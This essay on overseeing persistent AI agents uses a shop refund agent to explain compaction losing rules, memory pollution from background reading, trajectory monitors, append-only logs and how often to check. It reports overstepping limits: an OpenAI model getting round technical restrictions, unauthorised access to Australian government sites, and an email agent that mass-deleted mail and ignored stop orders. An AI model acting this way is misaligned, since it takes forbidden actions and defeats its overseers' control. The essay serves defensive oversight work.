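Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often this happens, because they were looking for vulnerabilities, and one example is enough to show a vulnerability. People also started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study is better evidence about agents under pressure from people than about agents left alone. It still gives owners a reason to compare the agent's report with an independent record. If the morning summary lists 14 refunds and the payment service lists 15, the owner knows to check the refunds first.

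### When the harm lies in the sequence

Suppose a customer pays €70 for a lamp that arrives late. On Monday the agent refunds €40 as an apology. On Wednesday she writes again and it sends her a €30 voucher, and on Friday she reports a scratch and it orders a free replacement. The shop has now given away €70 in refunds and vouchers, plus a second lamp. A check on single actions would allow all three, because each is within the agent's limits and responds to a real complaint.

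Averages can hide such sequences. Ten wrong refunds spread across a day and ten in a single wake-up both amount to about 1% of the agent's 960 daily actions, but the second pattern suggests that something went badly wrong during that wake-up. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how many violations occur at each step and how many whole episodes contain at least one. Step-level checks suit rules with no exceptions, such as never sending out a password, while episode-level figures are better for deciding whether to trust the agent with the job.

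*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) offers a useful question for a monitor to check while the agent is still running: does the work so far still match the task the owner delegated? By Friday in the lamp case, it clearly doesn't. But the shop agent will have woken about 190 times since Monday, and a monitor that starts afresh at every wake-up would find nothing wrong. The monitor therefore needs its own record across wake-ups, taken from the harness's logs instead of the agent's summaries. A monitor built on a language model also has a limited context window, so it can't reread three months of actions each time. A simple running total of what each customer has received would catch the lamp case more reliably than a model that reads everything.

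Research on such monitoring is thin. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with behaviour, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays acceptable over time. The counts, made after a single reviewer screened the papers, show where researchers have worked but not how good the work is. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), what counts as an acceptable trajectory remains an open problem, and developers who inspect an agent's steps while fixing a fault rarely turn those inspections into automatic tests.

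OpenAI found in practice that checking single actions was not enough. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes got round technical restrictions to finish its tasks. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access.

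OpenAI then built new tests from the observed failures and trained the model to remember instructions better over long stretches of work. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access, and said that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

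This is good evidence that harm from a sequence of actions is a real problem in a working system, but weaker evidence that the monitor solves it. OpenAI doesn't report the number of replayed cases, the detection rate or the false alarm rate, and no outside group checked the result. The replays were imperfect because the model does not always repeat the same action and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. They also covered only failures that the company already knew about. Because OpenAI changed the model's training as well as its monitoring, we can't tell from the quiet weeks after redeployment which change helped.

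The severity ratings also deserve some caution, because a missed case can turn out harmless for reasons the monitor should get no credit for. In one such case, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was permitted to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran.

### Which actions need a check beforehand

No owner can review all 960 actions before they run, so the owner has to decide which ones the agent must hold for review. Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, gives three criteria: stakes (how serious a failure would be), reversibility (how easily someone can correct it) and affordances (what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choose and combine tools freely or keep memory between sessions). The case for detecting failures as they happen is stronger when the stakes are higher,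 failures are harder to reverse and the agent's affordances are wider.

The report counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. By that standard, almost everything useful that the shop agent does is irreversible, including a two-line delivery update. Reversibility therefore can't sort its actions without help from the stakes, which the report rates as high where a message could create legal liability, for example. Applied to the shop, the criteria suggest something like this:

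| Action | Stakes and reversibility | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order or draft a reply | Nothing leaves the shop | Log |
| Send a standard delivery update | Irreversible, low stakes | Automatic check of recipient and order, then log |
| Refund an amount that matches the order and is within the limit | Hard to recover, modest stakes | Automatic check beforehand |
| Refund more than the limit, or refund a customer for the third time | Hard to recover, higher stakes | Owner approves |
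| Admit fault or promise compensation by email | Irreversible, possible legal liability | Owner approves |
| Delete a customer's record | Irreversible without a backup | Owner approves |
| Change its own schedule, limits or permissions | Affects every later run | Owner approves |

The Partnership on AI lists scheduling among its low-stakes examples, which makes sense for an assistant that books meetings. But when a persistent agent changes its own schedule, as in the last row, it changes how often it will act without anyone present.

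Affordances are the criterion the owner can most easily change. The shop agent keeps memory between sessions, which already puts it in the report's more demanding category. But the owner can replace a general payment tool with one that only refunds the card used for the order, up to the order's price. This makes many wrong refunds impossible and leaves fewer for the check beforehand to catch.

The criteria come from expert judgment, and the report sets no numerical thresholds for them. It also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly tuned monitors may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. In a separate report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, the Partnership on AI found that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records businesses need to monitor their agents. The shop owner can check for gaps in a few minutes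 by picking one of last night's refunds and trying to find the customer's email, the text in the model's context, the proposed payment, the service's reply and the bank account entry. If the context is missing, the owner can see that the agent paid but will have trouble finding out why.

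## Checking what one run passes on to the next

Between its 14:00 and 14:30 runs, the shop agent consists of the model's weights and its saved files, which include a transcript or summary of the session. An owner who opens the files at 14:15 can therefore read everything the agent will carry into its next run.

Software can compare the files before and after each run and show the owner only the lines that changed, since nobody will read the files in full 48 times a day. The owner can skim six new notes about customers in the evening, but if a run changes the refund limit, the harness can hold the next run until the owner has reviewed the change. The owner still has to judge how the model will interpret a line. "Be generous with regular customers" looks harmless, but the model may take it as permission to refund anyone who has ordered twice.

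Information passes from one stretch of work to the next when the harness compacts the context, when the agent writes to its long-term memory, and when the harness reloads saved files at wake-up. Each of these transfers can lose a rule, distort a fact or introduce a false claim.

### The instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta AI, lost control of an OpenClaw agent she had connected to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. After the agent had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, she asked it to propose emails to archive or delete from her real inbox and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

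The agent began deleting emails in bulk. At 18:00 Yue asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop, the last in capital letters. It kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended the process.

Yue says that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this account to her and describes the event more cautiously, as an attempt to delete emails. Her account would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages, which depends on how the harness delivers a stop message.

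If she is right, the good results on the toy inbox were no evidence of how the agent would handle the real one, because a small inbox never fills the context window. A shop owner who tests an agent on 20 sample emails has the same problem. The test needs to run long enough to trigger compaction at least once.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction can produce this behaviour. They gave an agent a mailbox, tools to list, read and delete emails, and an instruction much like Yue's. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

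Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the instruction. The agent broke the rule in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had omitted it (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). In the other 47 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing, so an owner who watched only its actions would not have known that the rule was gone. The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, but it can't establish what happened on her machine.

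### How often summaries lose rules

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a broader test with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was in the context. After a single compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials. For 81 of the compacted conversations, three other models judged whether the summary still contained the rule. They found it in 18 summaries, and the agent never broke the rule in those cases. In the other 63 cases, the agent broke it 40% of the time.

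Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. A careful model running the shop may therefore break the rules as often as a careless one would, if the careless one writes its summaries.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as spending limits, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and so don't need the text, but they won't have learned rules specific to one organisation, such as which refunds a shop owner wants to approve.

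Chen's absolute figures probably overstate the risk for agents that write longer summaries, because he kept the summaries very short. The models broke the rules in 28% of trials with a 15-word limit, but in only 7% with a 300-word limit. But repeated compaction increases the risk. In a separate test, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds, and a persistent agent may go through that many in a few busy days.

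Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found similar results with stronger models and more realistic work in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They tested models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on programming and research tasks that take hours. One task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the summary from the first compaction omitted about one of them, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

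Salle and colleagues give a convincing reason for the difference. A coding agent can reread its progress from disk, but a user's rule may exist only in the context. Scores for the two models with the largest context windows hardly changed when the harness compacted more often. A shop that judges its agent by the number of closed cases might therefore see no decline while the owner's rules disappear from the context.

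Loss rates vary too much to plan around a single figure. The summarising methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of users' constraints on average, but one model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98% on one kind of conversation and under 7% on another. The owner therefore has to measure the rate with the shop's own model, prompt and emails, for instance by searching each new summary for ten rules it should contain.

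### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store standing rules outside the text that the harness compacts and reinsert them word for word after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. In his main test, pinning brought violations back to zero for all seven models, and the pinned rule used about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of the permitted actions he tried, so the rule did not make them overcautious.

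A harness can get the same protection by putting the rule in the system message, the block of instructions that many harnesses leave untouched during compaction. When Chen did this, compaction caused no extra violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was an ordinary user message, as Yue's was, and by 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory.

The extra text adds almost no overhead, but the system still needs a way to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and adds any constraint it finds to a list. The list captured between 90% and 95% of the constraints. When asked to choose between an action that obeyed the rule and one that broke it, the main model chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction, which is little better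 than chance. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

Each entry in such a list should have an end date or a way to cancel it. Otherwise, if the owner writes "don't email Mrs Lind today" and the small model files it as a standing rule, the shop may never email her again. Chen adds that pinning works only for rules that someone can quote, and that it doesn't withstand every deliberate attempt to override a rule. He recommends sending real changes to the rules through a separate channel that other text can't imitate.

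An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In the session they describe in detail, the summary had changed a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, so a repeated rule would have conflicted with the summary's wrong description of the job. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports a similar weakness without compaction. Across 12 models, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%.

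This is hard to reconcile with Chen's result that no model broke a visible rule. The tests used different models, rules and conversations, and a shop owner can't know which test their shop will resemble. For the most important rules, limits built into the agent's tools are safer than written instructions. A payment tool that rejects any refund above €100 without the owner's approval works whether or not the model has seen the rule. If Yue's agent had lacked permission to delete emails, the lost instruction would have done far less harm. But each limit has to be programmed, and no tool can enforce an instruction to be patient with people whose parcels are late.

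### What background reading leaves in memory

Long-term memory has a different weakness, because it can take in claims the owner has never seen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, studied this in the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. By default, that version ran its heartbeats in the same session as the owner's conversation, so whatever the agent read in the background entered the context it later used to answer the owner. The chat window showed the owner almost none of it.

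The researchers built an isolated copy of a social network for AI agents, so that no real agent or user would see the misleading posts they put there. Five OpenClaw agents read the posts during heartbeats. All five used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but had different personas, from bold to sceptical. The researchers then asked the agents for help with nine matters that the posts had got wrong. These involved software versions with known security flaws, invented financial products with hidden risks, and academic papers that did not exist. The researchers tracked the misleading content from exposure to memory to behaviour.

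In the same session, under the most persuasive conditions, the agent with the bold persona gave misleading answers in 61% of cases and the sceptical one in 17%. The researchers then tested whether the misleading content would outlast the session. After some ordinary conversation, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, in wording that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the day and update the memory file. With the explicit request, the agents saved the misleading content in 91% of runs and gave misleading answers in a fresh session in 76%.

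These are the highest figures in the study. When no one asked the agents to save anything, they saved none of the content and the later session showed no effect. When the misleading post was one among 20, the agents saved it in at most 29% of runs and it affected a later session in at most 18%. Access to web search reduced the later effect to 11%. The lower figures are the better guide for an agent that browses a varied feed. But a shop agent reads every email addressed to it, so it may give a misleading message its full attention.

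The study is also limited because it used one small model, and a second copy of that model judged most of the answers. But the pathway doesn't require a hostile author or a hidden command. For example, a shop owner who tells the agent at 18:00 to "save everything important from today" may be approving notes on 40 emails that only the agent has read.

On 16 February 2026, an OpenClaw contributor proposed a fix that removes heartbeats from the session transcript when the agent has nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues consider the fix partial because the agent still does its background reading in the context it shares with the owner. Their measurements apply to the version before the fix.

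They suggest running heartbeats in a separate session, but they did not test this. The agent would lose some continuity, which OpenClaw shares the session to preserve. Suppose the owner writes at 13:50 that the courier is on strike and the agent should be lenient about delays. A separate heartbeat at 14:00 won't have this information unless it is in the shared notes. If background runs can also write to those notes, they can still pass on a false claim. To prevent this, the harness would have to hold their entries as proposals until the owner or an independent check accepts them.

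Another suggestion is to record the source of every memory, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes a failure called authority collapse. When software merges old memories into shorter ones, it may keep a claim but lose the limits on how far to rely on it. For example, "A customer says the owner promised her a full refund" becomes "the owner promised her a full refund". In tests the review cites, this happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that had followed.

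Using the label means adding a field to each note and making sure that every later merge preserves it. The label shows who made a claim but not whether the claim is still true.

### Logs that keep every version

If a false note gets into memory, the owner can use an append-only log to find out when it arrived and what the agent did because of it. Software can add entries to such a log but never change or delete them.

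*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system built around such logs. The system has ten append-only stores for facts, tasks, emails and so on, and works out its current state by replaying the entries in order. It also backs up the files with git, a version-tracking tool. Brady uses the logs alone to reconstruct a 56-second run from 28 March, which included six model calls and five tool calls.

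Springdrift also addresses two of the problems above. When the material for a new context is too long, it cuts the least important parts first and never cuts the agent's identity or status summary. It applies stricter checks to input that arrives by email or from a timer than to text that the operator types. These checks depend on input being labelled correctly. On 21 March the agent reported that messages from its own helper agents were reaching it as if the operator had typed them. Brady confirmed the fault and replaced the tool that caused it.

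The evidence comes from one copy of the system, run by one operator over 23 days. Brady did not remove parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and he presents the results as an illustration. They show that a small developer can keep a complete record, but not that the record leads to fewer errors.

The logs need little storage. They took up 41 megabytes, or about 650 megabytes a year at that pace. Privacy is a more serious problem for a shop, because if nothing is ever deleted from the logs, they will still contain the address of a customer who has asked the shop to erase her data.

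An append-only log is also a poor memory for the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory only grew did worse than agents with no memory. Cancelling the contradicted entries kept their accuracy up. The log should therefore keep every version of an entry for the owner, but the agent should see only the current one.

Springdrift halves the confidence assigned to a stored fact every 30 days. A fact that starts with confidence *c*₀ has confidence *c*₀ · 2^(−*t*/30) after *t* days, so a fact stored at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after a month and 0.1 after three. This suits a customer's delivery address but would be dangerous for the rule about approving large refunds, which does not become less valid with age. A harness should therefore store rules separately from facts.

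### Checking saved records before acting

Age is only a rough sign that a record is wrong, since some details, such as an order's payment status, can change within an hour. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) proposes a check that runs after the agent has loaded its records and chosen an action, but before the action takes effect.

StateWise first looks for the records that the action depends on. Let *S* be the saved records that the agent has loaded, *T* the task and *a* = *P*(*T*, *S*) the action that the planning model *P* proposes. StateWise removes or changes a single record *r* to give *S*ᵣ, then runs the model again. If *P*(*T*, *S*ᵣ) differs from *a*, the action depends on *r*, but the comparison has to allow for differences that arise by chance.

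Suppose the shop agent proposes to refund €60 because a note from Friday lists the refund as unpaid. Without the note, the model proposes to look up the order instead, so the refund depends on the note. StateWise would then check the fact against the payment records, using a read-only tool. If only a person can settle the question, StateWise refers it to one. It corrects the note, keeps the old version, and has the agent plan again. A separate check examines the new action, and the agent stops if a necessary fact is still uncertain.

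Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks in which they could make one saved record wrong and leave everything else the same:

| Saved records | Correct and safe outcome | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| One wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| The wrong one deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| One wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting a suspicious note makes the agent safer but hardly more useful, because the agent needed the information. StateWise also outperformed the ordinary agent with correct records, so its extra checks and questions must do more than undo the damage from one bad record.

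In a separate comparison, an agent that had to request approval for its actions took no unsafe ones but reached the right outcome in only 36% of tasks, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. Reminding the agent to refresh its information raised the figure to only 42%. Blocking an action also leaves the wrong record in place, where it can cause the same mistake again. In 32 sequences of four tasks, StateWise corrected the record during the first task, and the agent then completed all three later tasks correctly and safely in 91% of the sequences. With each of the other methods, the agent did so in no more than about 3%.

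The tests involved code, with one faulty record at a time and simulated answers from a developer. A shop's records are messier, and two notes about the same customer may both be wrong. The method also needs a reliable source to check records against. It can check a payment in a database, but not a note that a customer was rude on the telephone.

Every record that StateWise tests requires at least one more model call, so the owner would not want to use it for all 960 daily actions. If the agent makes 14 refunds a day and each depends on about five records, the check adds roughly 70 calls, which is manageable. Questions that only the owner can answer are a bigger problem, because a customer whose refund depends on one at 02:00 has to wait until the owner wakes up.

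## How often to check

The shop agent doesn't run in chat turns, so its owner has to choose how often to check it. A thorough check after every wake-up would mean 17,520 checks a year, each taking model calls or the owner's attention. A weekly check would require almost none of either, but a fault could go unnoticed for days.

### The square-root rule

Maintenance engineers face the same trade-off with machines. The simplest way to settle it uses three numbers: the cost of one check, *c*; the rate at which faults begin, *r* per hour; and the damage a fault does each hour it goes unnoticed, *d*. This method applies only to faults that last, such as a false note that causes wrong refunds until someone deletes it.

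If the owner checks every *T* hours, the checks cost *c*/*T* per hour. A fault can begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it runs for *T*/2 hours and does *d*·*T*/2 of damage. Since faults begin *r* times an hour, the expected damage is *r*·*d*·*T*/2 per hour:

cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *r*·*d*·*T*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *r*·*d*/2, equals zero, which gives:

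*T* = √(2*c*/(*r*·*d*))

Suppose a check costs €2, or about four minutes of the owner's time. A fault begins once every 100 hours on average (*r* = 0.01) and does €400 of damage an hour, for instance through five wrong refunds of €80. Then *T* = √(4/4) = 1 hour, so the owner should check after every second wake-up.

| Interval | Cost of checks per hour | Expected damage per hour | Total per hour |
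|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | €4.00 | €1.00 | €5.00 |
| 1 hour | €2.00 | €2.00 | €4.00 |
| 2 hours | €1.00 | €4.00 | €5.00 |
| 4 hours | €0.50 | €8.00 | €8.50 |
| 24 hours | €0.08 | €48.00 | €48.08 |

*Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, derives this formula as an approximation to an exact equation. With the shop's numbers, the exact equation gives an interval six seconds short of an hour. The approximation works well when faults are rare compared with checks. The formula has the same form as a classic one for how often a business should reorder stock, and similar reasoning applies to how often a harness should save a checkpoint.

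Rough estimates are good enough because the total changes little near its lowest point. If the owner's guess for *r* is four times too high or too low, the interval is wrong by a factor of two and the total rises by only 25%. However, the total for daily checks, including damage, is twelve times the total for hourly checks.

An owner who is asleep for eight hours and can't check can solve the formula for the damage rate at which eight hours would be the right interval: *d* = 2*c*/(*r*·*T*²), or about €6 an hour. At night the agent could still look up orders and draft replies, but it would have to leave almost all refunds until the morning.

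### When the failure rate is unknown or changes

The failure rate is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, especially for a new agent. Suppose the shop agent runs for 30 days, or 720 hours, and no check finds a fault. If the true rate were 3/720, or about 0.004 per hour, there would still be a 5% chance of a month without faults, so the owner can't safely assume a lower rate. At that rate the best interval is about an hour and a half, so a month without faults justifies checking only slightly less often. When the probability of failure is unknown, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* offers a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst-case cost.

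The failure rate can also change. *Inspection Policies* describes a method by Keller that sets the number of checks per hour to √(*r*(*t*)·*d*/(2*c*)), where *r*(*t*) is the failure rate at that moment. If the failure rate quadruples when the supplier replaces the agent's model, the owner should check twice as often, which for the shop means after every wake-up. The owner can return to hourly checks once the new model has a record of its own.

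The calculations so far assume that checks never miss a fault. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* covers checks that can. In the simplest case, each check finds an existing fault with probability *q*, and the average time to discovery rises from *T*/2 to *T*·(1/*q* − 1/2). If *q* is one half, faults last three times as long on average, and the shop's best interval falls from 60 minutes to about 35.

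This calculation assumes that every check has an independent chance of finding the fault. A monitor that never receives the customers' emails will miss an unjustified refund at 15:00 for the same reason it missed one at 14:00, and more frequent checks won't help until it receives them.

### Damage that a later check can't limit

The square-root rule fails when an action causes all its damage immediately and permanently. If the agent emails a customer to admit fault, the owner can't reduce the legal risk by finding the email sooner. Suppose each such failure costs a fixed sum *L*. The cost per hour is *c*/*T* + *r*·*L*, which keeps falling as *T* grows, so minimizing it means never checking.

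A check after the agent acts can't prevent the loss from that action, although it may prevent the next one, so the owner's money is better spent on a check beforehand. If that check costs *k* and reliably catches mistakes, it pays for itself when *p*·*L* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong and *L* is the loss if it is. Suppose one in 200 emails that admit fault is a mistake and each mistake costs €500. The expected loss is €2.50 per email, which justifies spending 50 cents of the owner's time on a check. For a routine delivery update with the same error rate, where a mistake costs €5, the expected loss is 2.5 cents, so only an automatic check is worth having.

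A spending limit also gives the owner more time to find a fault. The fault in the example could cost €9,600 in 24 hours, but a cap of €500 a day would stop the refunds after an hour and a quarter, until the next day. The cap doesn't limit what the agent can promise by email.

### Checks by the clock and checks by events

Instead of checking at fixed times, the owner could have software alert them when something unusual happens, such as more than 25 refunds in 24 hours when the normal number is 14. Control engineers use "Riemann sampling" for measuring at regular intervals and "Lebesgue sampling" for measuring when a value changes. The names come from Riemann integration, which divides up the horizontal axis, and Lebesgue integration, which divides up the vertical axis.

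*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) compares the two sampling methods for a quantity that wanders randomly and that a controller tries to keep near zero. It measures the controller's success by the quantity's variance, which is its average squared distance from zero.

The periodic controller measures and corrects the quantity every *h* units of time, which gives a variance of *h*·(3 + √3)/6. The event-based controller waits until the quantity reaches a limit, +*b* or −*b*, and then immediately resets it to zero. It acts every *b*² units of time on average, and the variance is *b*²/6. When both controllers act equally often, *b*² equals *h*, and the periodic controller's variance is 3 + √3 (about 4.7) times the event-based controller's. The periodic controller would have to act about 4.7 times as often to achieve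 the same variance.

Some of this advantage came from the instant reset. When Åström and Bernhardsson gave the periodic controller the same kind of reset, the ratio fell to 3, so most of the improvement came from the timing. When the controllers acted rarely, the advantage was greater for unstable systems, in which errors compound.

An event-based check still requires something to detect the event. Åström and Bernhardsson therefore also consider a controller that measures very often but acts only when the quantity leaves its limits. By their formula, taking 100 measurements per average interval between corrections makes the variance only about 5% higher than measuring continuously would. It saves corrections rather than measurements, which suits the shop because software can count refunds after every tool call for almost nothing, while each check by the owner costs €2.

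Refund counts also seem a good fit for event-based checks. *ZeLiC and ZeChipC* (2019) points out that sampling a signal when it changes works well if the signal stays constant for a while and then varies suddenly. The owner should still set a minimum time between alerts, or a faulty run could send 30 in three minutes. *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* (2008) found that a controller with such a minimum could still outperform a periodic one, with less variance and fewer corrections.

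The figure of 4.7 doesn't apply to the shop because it is for a single quantity that moves at random and a correction that always works. The shop owner has to guess which number will reveal a fault, and a count that stays just below its limit for weeks triggers nothing unless the monitor adds up evidence over many checks.

### Why a silent agent still needs a timed check

A night without alerts doesn't prove that all went well, and neither does a heartbeat with nothing to report. The agent may have stopped waking up, the program that sends the alerts may have crashed, or a fault may not have changed the number being monitored. For example, if a bad note leads the agent to refund the wrong 14 customers a day, the daily refund count stays at its usual 14.

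*Inspection Policies* analyses a similar problem with a hospital's standby generator. If the generator breaks, nobody finds out until someone tests it or the power fails. One way to choose the interval between tests is to find the longest one that keeps the chance of a broken generator during a power cut below a chosen level.

The shop's alert system is also a standby unit. Suppose it breaks once a year on average and the owner tests it every *T* days. It will then be down for about *T*/2 days a year. To keep the chance that it is down below 1%, the owner needs *T*/2 to be less than 3.65 days, which means testing it every week. The owner could feed a fake refund above the limit into the monitor and see whether the phone rings. A timer outside the agent's harness should start the test, because a crash of the harness would stop any timer inside it. At the same time, the owner can read a few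 refunds that triggered no alert.

An incident at OpenAI shows how long a problem can remain hidden. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to a portal for Medicare statistics to 19 June, Australian time, and reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. In that time, an agent running at the shop agent's pace would wake 2,592 times and take almost 52,000 actions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that a separate incident in July had prompted OpenAI to review its earlier activity, so the date of discovery depended on an unrelated event.

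The delay continued after discovery. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 29 days later, and the agency's security team first looked at the email almost 36 hours after that. The square-root rule doesn't account for this kind of waiting. If the owner takes *w* hours to respond after a check finds a fault, the expected cost rises by *r*·*d*·*w* per hour, whatever the interval between checks. If the shop's monitor checks every hour but the owner takes eight hours to answer its alerts, the wait adds €32 per hour to a total of €4. The owner would then save far more by answering sooner, or by letting the monitor pause refunds by itself, than by checking more often.

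### When observations go missing

Some scheduled checks never happen, because the owner is travelling or the monitor times out. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues studied how many observations can go missing before an estimate becomes unreliable. A Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Their work was motivated by wireless sensor networks, where measurements can get lost in transit.

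In the simplest case, the error in the estimate grows by a factor *a* at each step without an observation. The error's variance then grows by *a*², plus some added noise. An observation brings the variance back down to a limited size. If observations arrive independently with probability *p*, the expected variance carried forward is multiplied by (1 − *p*)·*a*² at each step. It stays bounded only if that product is less than 1, which means:

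*p* > 1 − 1/*a*²

For *a* = 1.1, the minimum is about 17%, and for *a* = 1.25 it is 36%. In a simulation with *a* = 1.25, Sinopoli and colleagues found that the error grew dramatically when 30% of observations arrived but not when 40% did. The formula is exact for a single quantity, but for linear systems with several quantities it gives only a lower bound in general. Mo and Sinopoli note in *A Characterization of the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that the original work could not calculate the critical value for all such systems.

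This result applies to language-model agents only by analogy. An agent's behaviour is not a single number that grows by a fixed factor, and the shop owner has no value of *a* to put into the formula. Many errors don't compound. A wrong refund on Monday doesn't necessarily make Tuesday's refunds worse, although a false note may if later runs build on it. The result therefore doesn't establish that checking 17% of wake-ups is enough for the shop.

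The analogy still helps with irregular checks. Suppose the difference between what the owner believes about the agent and what it is doing grows by 10% per wake-up. If the owner checks every tenth wake-up without fail, this error grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, between checks. Another owner checks whenever there is time, which amounts to a 10% chance at each wake-up. Both check equally often on average, but the second owner's 10% chance is below the 17% minimum. The expected squared error therefore grows without limit, because the error becomes so large during the rare long stretches without a check.

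A bounded error can still be very large. If checks happened exactly once a day, the same error would grow by a factor of 97 before each correction.

Checks at exactly regular times have a weakness when the system moves in cycles. In *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, Park and Sahai proved that small random shifts in the observation times remove the extra losses that such cycles can cause. In the shop, an owner who always looks at 08:00 could miss a wrong price list that loads at 01:00 and disappears at 07:00. Randomly shifting the check by up to half an hour wouldn't help much here, but an occasional check at 03:00 would.

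### Counting actions as well as hours

A dormant agent's files normally stay the same, so an owner who checks twice between wake-ups learns nothing new the second time unless something outside the agent has altered the files. But on a busy day, urgent emails may wake the agent so often that it takes 120 actions an hour instead of 40, which creates three times as many opportunities for error between hourly checks.

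The owner can apply the square-root rule to actions instead of hours. At 40 actions an hour, one fault per 100 hours is one per 4,000 actions, and €400 of damage an hour is €10 per action. The best interval is √(2 × 2/(10/4,000)), or 40 actions. That is a check every 20 minutes in the rush before Christmas, at 120 actions an hour, and every eight hours on a quiet Sunday, at five. Since looking up an order does no damage, the owner could improve the count by including only refunds, emails and changes to durable state.

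Elapsed time still matters because the agent's files go out of date while it is dormant. A test based only on the action count would never flag an agent that has taken no actions since Friday. *Inspection Policies* mentions a similar problem with stored missiles, which become less reliable as their parts deteriorate.

If the agent has been dormant for longer than a set time, perhaps a day, the harness should compare the open cases with the payment records before the agent's first action, because a check 40 actions later would come too late. A lease on the payment password should also be measured in hours or days, not actions, because someone else could use the password while the agent is inactive.

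## Deciding when the evidence justifies stepping in

Monitoring software can check every action the shop agent takes, but some warnings will be wrong. The owner therefore needs a rule for when a warning justifies holding a refund or waking someone at 03:00. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, an agent taking 960 actions a day would trigger about one false alarm a day, and a company with fifty such agents would get about 48 a day.

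### False alarms when the work never ends

A false alarm rate per action makes sense for a task that finishes. If a tester runs the agent once for 20 actions, the chance of a false alarm is 2%. The shop agent runs continuously, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 62% after a day and 99.9% after a week, and lowering the rate only delays the first false alarm.

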